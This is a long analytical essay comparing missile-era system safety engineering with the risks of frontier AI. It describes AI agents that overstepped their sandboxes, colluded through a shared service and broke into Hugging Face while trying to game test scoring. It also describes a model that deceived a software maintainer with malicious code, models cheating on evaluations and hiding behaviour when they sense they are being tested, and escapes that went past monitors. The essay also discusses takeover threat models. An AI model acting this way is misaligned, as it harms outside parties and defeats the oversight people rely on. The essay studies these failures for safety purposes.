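Stieglitz's problem, that nobody can prove what prevented an accident, remains even when engineers do excellent work. Suppose they correct 100 hazards, each with a 5 percent chance of causing one accident over the life of a fleet. On average they prevent five accidents, but each hazard had a 95 percent chance of causing none even if left uncorrected.

Even a perfect comparison might not reveal the benefit. If an identical fleet without the corrections had 20 accidents and the corrected fleet had 15, the difference could be due to chance. And after the Defense Department made system safety mandatory for every service, few similar fleets were left without it.

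Engineers can instead point to hazards they caught. The Air Force Safety Agency gives two examples besides the radar fault on the Pave Low helicopter:

- On the F-18, designers proposed letting hotter air from the engines flow through the aircraft's ducts. A safety engineer persuaded them that this could start a fire. He also had them make sure that the shutoff valve would close if it lost power.
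- On the B-52, a safety engineer noticed what would happen if the front attachments of a cruise missile released but the rear ones held. The missile and part of its mounting would tear away from the wing, badly damaging it and possibly the tail.

These cases are good evidence that analysts can find serious hazards before an accident. They do not show how many hazards the analysts missed, or whether a designer or a ground test would have found the ones they caught. The agency also chose these cases to illustrate success.

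Safety analysis can be worth paying for even without much proof that it prevents accidents. The contractor's part of the F-14 safety program cost about $5 million over ten years, less than a third of the price of one aircraft, so it would have paid for itself with even a one in three chance of saving a single F-14. This estimate leaves out the cost of government staff and of correcting the problems the analysts found, but it also puts no value on the lives of the crew.

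### Whether analysts find the right hazards

A stronger test would start with accidents and check whether earlier hazard analyses had listed their causes. That requires both the original analysis and the accident report, and investigators often leave the analysis out of the report. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* examined five spacecraft and rocket accidents that occurred between 1996 and 1999. She was surprised that most of the official reports left out the projects' safety programs.

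The closest thing to a count in her paper is a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially dangerous errors came mostly from written requirements that did not match what the spacecraft needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. A review of the whole system should catch both kinds of error. But testing caught these, and the study cannot show how many errors got past both review and testing.

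The individual accidents suggest that finding a hazard is not enough to prevent an accident. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the programmers had not learned of it. The lander was most likely lost because its software registered the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

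Engineers on the European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The project's partners agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the software requirements, so information needed for the analysis was missing from the start. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, which produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside. The main computer and its backup both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. An analyst could have found the fault by comparing the old software's limits with the new trajectory.

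Leveson chose accidents that involved software, so her cases cannot show how often similar projects succeeded despite the same weaknesses.

### The Milstar loss

The Milstar launch of April 1999 is the best documented of Leveson's cases in which managers had cut back on safety work. Her paper *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* traces how an error typed by an engineer left the satellite in a useless orbit.

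The rocket's upper stage, Centaur, used a software filter to keep it from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite. The satellite's manufacturer had decided the filter was unnecessary, but Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, kept it for consistency. An engineer preparing the flight software could not find the original data file and typed five of the filter's constants by hand. He entered one as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476.

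With the wrong constant, the software calculated that Centaur was not rolling even when it was. The stage rocked back and forth, then tumbled, and used up the propellant that kept it pointed in the right direction. Centaur released the satellite in an orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles high instead of at 22,300 miles.

Several checks could have caught the mistake:

- A second engineer compared the constants with the correct list, but the two printouts used different number formats and he missed the error.
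- Quality assurance staff checked only that the form had the right signatures.
- Two test groups ran simulations with other values in place of the constants that would fly.
- A week before launch, engineers at Cape Canaveral noticed that the measured roll rate was too low. They reported it by voice mail and email, and colleagues in Denver assumed that a planned software change explained it.
- On launch day another engineer checked the sensors, but the checking program used default constants, so everything looked normal.

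The Air Force office in charge had cut its outside support for monitoring the software by more than half since 1994, because it believed the software was mature and had not had problems before. It also imposed no safety standard on the project. Military standards were out of favor by then. Leveson writes that Defense Secretary William Perry abolished them all in 1994, but the Air Force Safety Agency reports that managers could still specify the system safety standard with a waiver.

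Leveson argues that a hazard analysis would have identified the constants as critical, and that someone would then have controlled how engineers entered them. This is plausible, since anyone who asked what would happen if the filter gave a false reading would soon have found that it could cause a loss of control. The accident report does not mention such an analysis, and she infers from this that nobody did one. The cuts also coincided with company mergers, during which the project had lost many of the people who understood the software, so we cannot tell from this accident how much the cuts alone mattered.

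More realistic testing would also have caught the error. After the accident, both test groups found that they could have run their simulations with the real constants, and that doing so would have exposed it.

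## The arguments for and against applying the lesson to frontier AI

The Milstar launch failed because its software used a wrong number, although no part broke. Some safety engineers think accidents like this show why AI developers should not rely on releasing a system and correcting it later. Other critics of trial and error worry that a single failure of a very capable AI could leave nobody able to correct it. Defenders of learning from use reply that warnings will come before serious failures, early enough for developers to act.

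### Software that does what its designers asked

Leveson's *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* describes a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile, as planned. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile. The software worked as its designers intended, and testing the launcher and the missiles separately would not have revealed the danger.

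Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applied this reasoning to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One of his cases is the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticized Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and too little effort to keep them attentive. As with the pilots of the 1950s, blaming the driver alone would have left the design of her job unchanged.

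The safety engineers' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Serious accidents with complex software come mostly from flawed requirements and from interactions among software, people and equipment.
2. Tests of an AI model alone cannot reveal these hazards, because they depend on who uses the model and what it is connected to.
3. Nobody can test every combination in the whole system.
4. The technology changes too fast for experience with one design to protect the next.
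5. Developers therefore have to analyze the whole system for hazards from the start.

Dobbe supports the first premise by quoting Leveson's claim that nearly all serious software accidents over 20 years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. He gives no count, so it is uncertain whether flawed requirements caused most of these accidents, but the argument needs them to have caused only a substantial share.

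In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because safety depends on how people use a system and a general-purpose model has no particular use. He is right that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, but engineers can still analyze one use at a time, and an unreliable model can be part of a safe system. In Dobbe's own example, pilots can cope with a wrong weather forecast because they get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

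This argument is the most closely connected to the missile programs, mainly through Leveson. Dobbe's own examples are cars, airliners and public services. Leveson's claim about interactions fits the later Atlas F explosions well, but her claim that those explosions led to the safety requirements does not fit the dates. The argument about AI depends only on her claim about interactions.

Her history also contains a better example of controlling a hazard in advance. According to Leveson, the United States used to lose a submarine in peacetime every two to three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program to keep water out of submarines and help them recover from flooding. Over the next 57 years, the Navy lost no submarine in the program. At the old rate, it would have lost about 19 to 28. Other improvements may have contributed to this record. SUBSAFE shows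 that an organization can control a hazard it understands, but it doesn't show that an organization can find an unknown one, because the Navy already knew that flooding sank submarines.

### Analyzing the company around the model

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried hazard analysis on an imaginary AI company, which they modeled on public documents from real ones. The company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, and lets it change the company's own code. One of their methods was System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed:

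1. List the losses to prevent, such as losing control of the company's code.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them, such as safeguards too weak for the model's actual abilities.
3. Draw a diagram of who controls what, including the commands people give and the information they get back.
4. Ask how each command could be unsafe. People might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon.
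5. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, and change the system to prevent it.

Even if no part of the system breaks, safety staff might order an agent's shutdown too late because an alert was stuck in a queue or because they had to wait for approval. If monitoring takes 30 minutes and the agent acts every ten seconds, it will have taken 180 actions before anyone sees the first.

The other methods revealed different weaknesses. The published policies identified someone who could expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody with equivalent power to restrict it. Monitors tuned to an old model might miss what its replacement does. Human reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they might check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

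Carlucci and colleagues found these problems without looking inside the model. But they had no data from a real company, so they could not confirm that the problems occur or estimate how likely they are. They also acknowledge that one of their methods assumes nobody is deliberately working around the controls, which an AI system might do.

They adopted the missile engineers' aim of finding hazards early but rejected fault trees, the best-known method from the Minuteman program, because fault trees focus on failed components and assume a clear triggering event. Loss of control over an AI system might instead develop gradually while every component works.

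*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and Hong, 2026) proposes turning the results of STPA into rules that software can enforce. For example, a rule might stop an agent from sending email outside the company after it has opened a confidential file. The rule would work even if nobody could predict when the agent would try to send one.

The main difficulty is that engineers cannot read a trained model as they can read a wiring diagram. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that traditional software safety methods rely on people having explicitly programmed how the system makes decisions. A modern AI model instead learns how to make decisions during training, and what it learns is stored in a vast set of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. An engineer studying an Atlas silo could trace which pumps would lose power when a crew opened a switch,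 but no comparable diagram shows what will make a model delete a file.

Outside rules avoid part of this problem, but only for actions that engineers have thought to forbid and whose results the model cannot achieve another way. Dobbe also concedes that it is naive to expect system safety methods to transfer straightforwardly to AI, and he treats this as a reason to consider not using AI at all in some settings. The objection shows that hazard analysis alone cannot make a model safe, but it gives no reason to think that trial and error would be safer.

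### A failure nobody could repair

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a different argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had summarized it earlier in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The argument can be laid out like this:

1. If progress continues, some AI system will be able to overpower humanity.
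2. Developers do not know how to make sure that such a system would not want to.
3. Until then, people can observe failures and correct them. After a successful takeover, they cannot.
4. A system that could win has an option that weaker systems lacked, so good behavior by the weaker ones is poor evidence of how it will act.
5. The methods for controlling such a system therefore have to work the first time.

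The argument allows for gradual progress, which could still eventually reach the threshold. It also allows for developers learning a lot beforehand. NASA learned a great deal from ground tests and two uncrewed flights before it sent astronauts around the Moon on a Saturn V, but the crew still depended on those lessons applying to a new kind of flight. The dispute is over how well lessons from weaker AI systems would apply to more capable ones.

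A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer thinks the thesis depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If any of the first four premises is false, the conclusion does not follow.

The closest precedent in the missile programs is the Fletcher committee's fear of an unintended launch. The committee also thought it would be wrong to wait for experience to reveal the fault. But it could describe the event precisely and recommend a separate lock to prevent it, and a missile cannot look for ways around a lock. An accidental launch might also have left survivors who could investigate and change the design. The Minuteman precedent therefore supports analysis before a catastrophe, but not the claim that nobody could learn from one afterward.

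*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that nearly all theories of how machines learn assume the learner can recover from any error, so they do not cover this situation either. The paper describes an agent that can ask a mentor for help and, under standard assumptions, eventually does nearly as well as the mentor, even when some mistakes are irreparable. This is promising for an AI surgeon working beside a human one, but it is less helpful when no human knows the right answer.

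### Faults that testing hides

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that trial and error can fail long before an AI could take over. In his example, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages. The programmers learn to make the software fail silently, so the executive sees fewer errors while customers have as many problems as before.

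Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in much the same way. People judge a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of what those people approve of. The training discourages faults that people notice, but it may favor faults they overlook.

Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which reviewers can see 80. Training makes 72 of those 80 disappear from view. In the good case, all 72 are gone, which leaves 28 faults, 20 of them hidden. In the bad case, half of the 72 have only changed into forms that reviewers miss, which leaves 64 faults, 56 of them hidden. Reviewers see the number of faults fall from 80 to eight in both cases, so they cannot tell which case they are in.

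Engineers could make a similar mistake with missiles. If they adjusted a gyroscope to cancel an error in the gravity map, test flights would hit their targets, but the map would still be wrong. Wentworth does not use this example or any other from the missile programs. His main historical case is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly while its harm to people took decades to become clear.

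Wentworth also describes people who do not know what to ask. Someone might have an AI design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works perfectly, and share the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Asking experts helps only if people can recognize a good expert. If two advisers disagreed about whether a strange powder would explode, a medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could not easily tell which was right. An AI agent that relies on a human mentor would face the same problem if the mentor knew as little as the lord.

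Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails, because humanity would probably survive the cases where it works. This is a sensible way to choose research topics, but it does not show how likely trial and error is to fail. His examples show that developers can fool themselves, but not that they usually will. Other tests might also expose faults that human reviewers miss.

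### The case for learning from use

Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes the opposing case in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). His employer releases AI systems to the public, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his reasons can be judged separately:

1. AI abilities improve continuously, and different abilities pass the human level at different times.
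2. Dangerous tendencies will therefore cause smaller accidents before they can cause the largest ones.
3. Real use will reveal some faults that laboratory tests miss.
4. People can use each generation of AI to strengthen their defenses and study how to control the next.
5. Developers should therefore release systems in stages and learn from what goes wrong.

Barak also disputes the idea that people cannot control what they do not fully understand. Barak's example is Microsoft Windows, which has tens of millions of lines of code. People still find security holes in it after decades, yet its developers can shape it and people can use it. This is a fair reply to a demand for complete understanding. But the developers fix Windows after each flaw is discovered, which works only because its failures so far have been survivable.

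He criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for discussing accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. Those successes matter for judging how often complex technology fails, but they would not show that a fatal failure can be repaired.

Some missile history supports Barak, though he does not rely on it. Atlas D became much more reliable after its early explosions, but its successor, Atlas E, also began with failures. Gradual development did not guarantee that lessons would carry over, though the Air Force survived those failures and could keep learning.

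### Whether a dangerous system would give warning

Learning from use works only if people can see the failures and survive them. The hardest case is an AI system that behaves well because it expects to lose if it resists too early. In the discussion below Barak's review, one commenter imagines that AI systems can reliably hide their intentions above a certain level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level. Developers could then catch and study only systems below the first level, but would need methods that work up to the second. The systems they caught might also differ in important ways from those that stayed hidden.

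In a reply, a defender of the review calls this unlikely. For it to happen, a model would have to care only about a future takeover, regard later models as allies, and never reveal itself in the meantime, even though it still made mistakes at other tasks. The defender expects such tendencies to change gradually and cause visible failures along the way, but concedes that people might explain those failures away.

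Much therefore depends on whether the ability to deceive develops well before the ability to take over. If it does, years without an incident would be little evidence of safety. Otherwise, early systems should make clumsy attempts that developers can study. Even then, success is uncertain. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. It still describes trying this with a superintelligent system as reckless and likely to fail.

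Warnings also have to come early enough to act on. The same defender of Barak's review suggests that the length of the tasks AI can complete is roughly quadrupling every year. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in two years, which is how long a major change to Minuteman could take. Developers can retrain a model much faster than that, but changing laws, security practices and public services may take longer.

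Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the speed of AI's effects on the world will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on those abilities. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense. If they are right, institutions have some time to notice failures and can make many of them less harmful, for example by keeping backups or ways to work without AI.

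Resilience makes trial and error safer by limiting the damage from faults, whether or not developers can predict them. It answers Yudkowsky and Soares's argument only if the safeguards could also stop a system that was trying to defeat them. The empty ocean off Cape Canaveral made exploding test missiles tolerable, but it would have offered no protection against an accidental launch toward the Soviet Union.

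## Which of the missile-era conditions hold for frontier AI

The disagreement over learning from use is partly about facts, and the incidents and test results of 2025 and 2026 provide many of the relevant ones. This section uses them to check whether five conditions that mattered in the missile programs hold for frontier AI.

| Condition | Missiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a test | Every flight used up a missile | Does not hold |
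| Realism of tests | Nobody could test a missile in a nuclear war | Partly holds |
| Dangers between parts | Contributed to at least three silo explosions | Holds |
| Size of the worst loss | An accidental nuclear explosion or launch | Partly holds |
| Power to impose requirements | One customer wrote the contracts | Partly holds |

### Cost of a test

Each Atlas flight used up a missile that cost about $1.8 million, so the Air Force could not fly enough of them to find rare faults. Training a frontier model is expensive too, but testing it does not use it up. Developers can test the same model repeatedly or run thousands of copies at once.

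After learning that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for similar cases. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test or training task, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That is about 160,000 times the 2,995 faultless flights needed to show that a missile was 99.9 percent reliable, but the transcripts came from different models and tasks, so they were not repetitions of a single test.

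Even when trials are cheap, testing can miss rare faults that will still cause many failures, because the public uses AI on a huge scale. If testers run three million trials without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in a million. At 100 million requests a day, that rate still allows up to about 100 failures a day.

Learning from failures also requires noticing them. A missile explosion was obvious immediately, but an AI failure can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins but missed some tests in which the model had internet access. The company did not find a fourth break-in until August 2026, about seven months after it happened.

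Cost therefore doesn't give AI developers a reason to give up trial and error. A failed test may still impose costs on outsiders, as when Starship debris disrupted airline flights. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to investigate a break-in that began as another company's test, and then repair the damage.

### Realism of tests

The Air Force could not test its missiles in a nuclear war, so engineers combined partial tests and made assumptions about the rest. AI developers, by contrast, can study a released model in real use every day. But they cannot safely give a model a real chance to do something catastrophic, so they have to simulate the situation, and the model may detect the simulation.

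The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, described this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the figure does not show that 96 percent of the results were misleading.

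Suppose a model did change its behavior when it detected signs of a test. If it misbehaved in 1 of every 100 real cases but never when it detected such signs, and it detected them in 96 percent of simulations, testers would see the misbehavior about once in 2,500 trials. They would need about 7,500 trials, instead of about 300, for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They could run that many, but if the model detected signs of a test every time, no number of trials would reveal the fault.

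Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The percentages also depend on another AI model's judgment of what was happening inside the audited model.

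A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated cannot fully explain its behaviour.

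This condition partly holds. Developers have far more evidence from ordinary use than the Air Force had from war, but they rely on simulations for the most dangerous situations. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews, lists how much those simulations prove among the main disagreements between experts.

### Dangers between parts

Interface hazards helped destroy several missile silos. Something similar happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

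OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Several circumstances then combined:

- OpenAI had given some agents impossible tasks by mistake.
- The agents had been given a lot of time and were very persistent.
- They all used the same internal software service, and they found a way to exchange messages through it.
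- The service had security flaws that let them reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the independent groups METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program.

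This was only partly an interface hazard, because the service had flaws and the agents' tendency to cheat was a fault in the models. But a test of one agent in one sandbox could not have shown what hundreds would do together. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run.

An engineer could have found part of the danger beforehand by asking what the supposedly isolated agents had in common. OpenAI also had warnings. According to its technical report on the incident, agents began leaving one another messages in May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided the test could continue. In early July the company found that agents had taken control of the shared service. It closed the weaknesses they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents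 began getting around the controls by a different route.

Engine failures had recurred in much the same way on the early Atlas flights. Information also failed to reach the right people at OpenAI, as it had in some of the missile programs. The managers responsible for incident response did not realize how important the messages were.

The break-in at Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the peak.

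Anthropic's four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner, had a simpler cause. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. The instructions would have been harmless on an isolated computer, and the connection would have been less dangerous if the instructions had said it was real.

AISI's tests had similar weaknesses. In the July case, the institute deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that these choices enabled the behavior to some degree. In a separate test, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation system from outside, which triggered a security alert but did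 no damage.

Developers sometimes use the model they are testing to help maintain the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug their own evaluation systems. A badly behaved model could use such access to sabotage the test, though IAPS presents this only as a risk.

The condition holds for frontier AI, probably more strongly than it did for missiles. An AI agent can search for connections that its developers did not know about, whereas a faulty missile part, such as a leaking fuel line, stayed where engineers had installed it.

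### Size of the worst loss

Air Force officials knew what their worst accident would be, and nobody disputed that a nuclear weapon could cause it. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable loss and how likely that is.

Anthropic's own assessment is near the low end. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low". Anthropic had previously rated it "very low" but became less certain after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company sells these models, so it has an interest in a low rating, although it raised the rating here.

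The rating rests on a longer argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Two of its claims are that severe, widespread, undetected misalignment is very unlikely and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The Fletcher committee, which worried about overlooked failures on Minuteman, would probably have started by questioning the second. Anthropic acknowledges that models' abilities might change suddenly and that models might recognize tests more often than it believes.

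Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers current models low-risk but puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). His estimate is compatible with the company's assessment because the company rated its present models, while Hubinger was also thinking about later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods. By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that AI will reach superintelligence even if it automates AI research.

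The break-ins so far have been survivable. OpenAI reports that the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data, though the agents did obtain some of Hugging Face's internal data and private code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI's July case caused no real-world harm. The maintainer did not accept the malicious code.

These failures also led to repairs. OpenAI announced changes to how it contains, monitors and trains its models and how it responds to incidents. AISI improved its sandboxes and monitoring, and it no longer turns on internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Some earlier evidence suggests that repeated testing and repair can work. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time AISI's testers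 needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system.

The failures so far fit Barak's prediction that smaller accidents will come first, but people would also see a series of survivable failures if an unsurvivable one were still to come. The condition partly holds, because informed people take a catastrophic loss seriously but disagree about whether it is likely and what it would look like.

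### Power to impose requirements

The Air Force was the only customer for its missiles, so it could require safety analysis in its contracts. Frontier AI companies sell to millions of customers, none of whom can set such terms, so governments would have to require the analysis by law.

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

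The law may not cover the tests that went wrong. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts those tests outside the Commission's reach. Similarly, the Air Force's first requirement for whole missile systems did not cover the crews' later rehearsals.

The US Congress is still considering proposals to regulate AI. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. The bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The companies' outside evaluators would not need a license. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already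 before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) that Congress was struggling to work out how to regulate a technology that moves so fast.

Much outside testing is therefore voluntary. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that several companies have chosen to let outsiders test models before release. They can also decline. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so. AISI did test its successor, Mythos 5.2, before release.

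Companies can also control what outside reviewers publish. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A missile contractor, by contrast, could not have vetoed the Air Force's opinion of its safety plan.

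Rules for a few leading companies would also fail to cover models that anyone can download. AISI found that two recent downloadable models were as good at cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A regulator that wanted to keep a dangerous ability out of general use might have only a few months before that ability appeared in a downloadable model.

The condition partly holds. The European Commission can now make demands of every company that sells in Europe, but it has little experience using these powers on frontier models. The Air Force approved a contractor's safety methods early and paid for the work, so it could influence the design in a way that a regulator inspecting a finished model cannot.

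### Systems that respond to being tested

Unlike a missile, an AI model may behave differently when it is being watched. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, summarizes several examples from AISI's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less of this text when told that a program was monitoring them.

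This makes it harder to catch a misbehaving agent. Agents produce too much activity for people to read, so developers often have one AI model check another's actions and reasoning. AISI tested how often models could escape from a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that was shown only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

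That figure comes from a version with its safeguards turned off, which still refused to take part in 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had expected.

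It is also harder to know whether a repair has worked when a model can tell that it is being tested. When Atlas engineers corrected a fault and it did not return, they had some evidence that they had found the cause. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests for the conduct seen in AISI's July incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have removed the fault, or the newer models may have recognized the test.

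### Copies that share a flaw

AI agents can influence one another, whereas a leak in one Titan II missile did not cause leaks in others. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the Hugging Face attack, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. The agents ran on only a few models, so a tendency in one model could appear in hundreds of agents at once. Missiles of the same design could also share a flaw, as the leaking Titan IIs did.

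Copies of a model do not always behave identically. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. A tester who ran the model only once would probably have seen no such action.

Models from different companies can also share a fault. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Järviniemi and colleagues found behavior similar to Mythos 5's in other companies' models.

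A shared flaw is especially dangerous when one model monitors another. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and its monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If the two errors are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If instead, in a tenth of the harmful cases, the flaw that causes the harmful action also makes the monitor miss it, harmful actions get through about 11 times as often. Minuteman's designers had the same problem with their shared cable.

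But copying also makes repairs easier. The Air Force had to recall its leaking Titan IIs and repair them one at a time, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace every copy at once. It cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded.

### Fast successive releases

Six series of the Atlas missile made their first flights between June 1957 and August 1961, about one every ten months. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks later. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, on tasks whose results can be checked. METR's observations date from 23 September, about three weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1.

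Investigations take longer than the gap between model releases. AISI detected its incident with Mythos 5 on 28 July and published its study of the model's behavior on 23 October. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed 17 days later. Concurrency had caused a similar problem in the missile programs.

Fast releases can also speed up repairs, because a company can build what it has learned into a new model within weeks. But each new model may bring new faults, as each new Atlas did, and testers have only weeks to find them before the next release.
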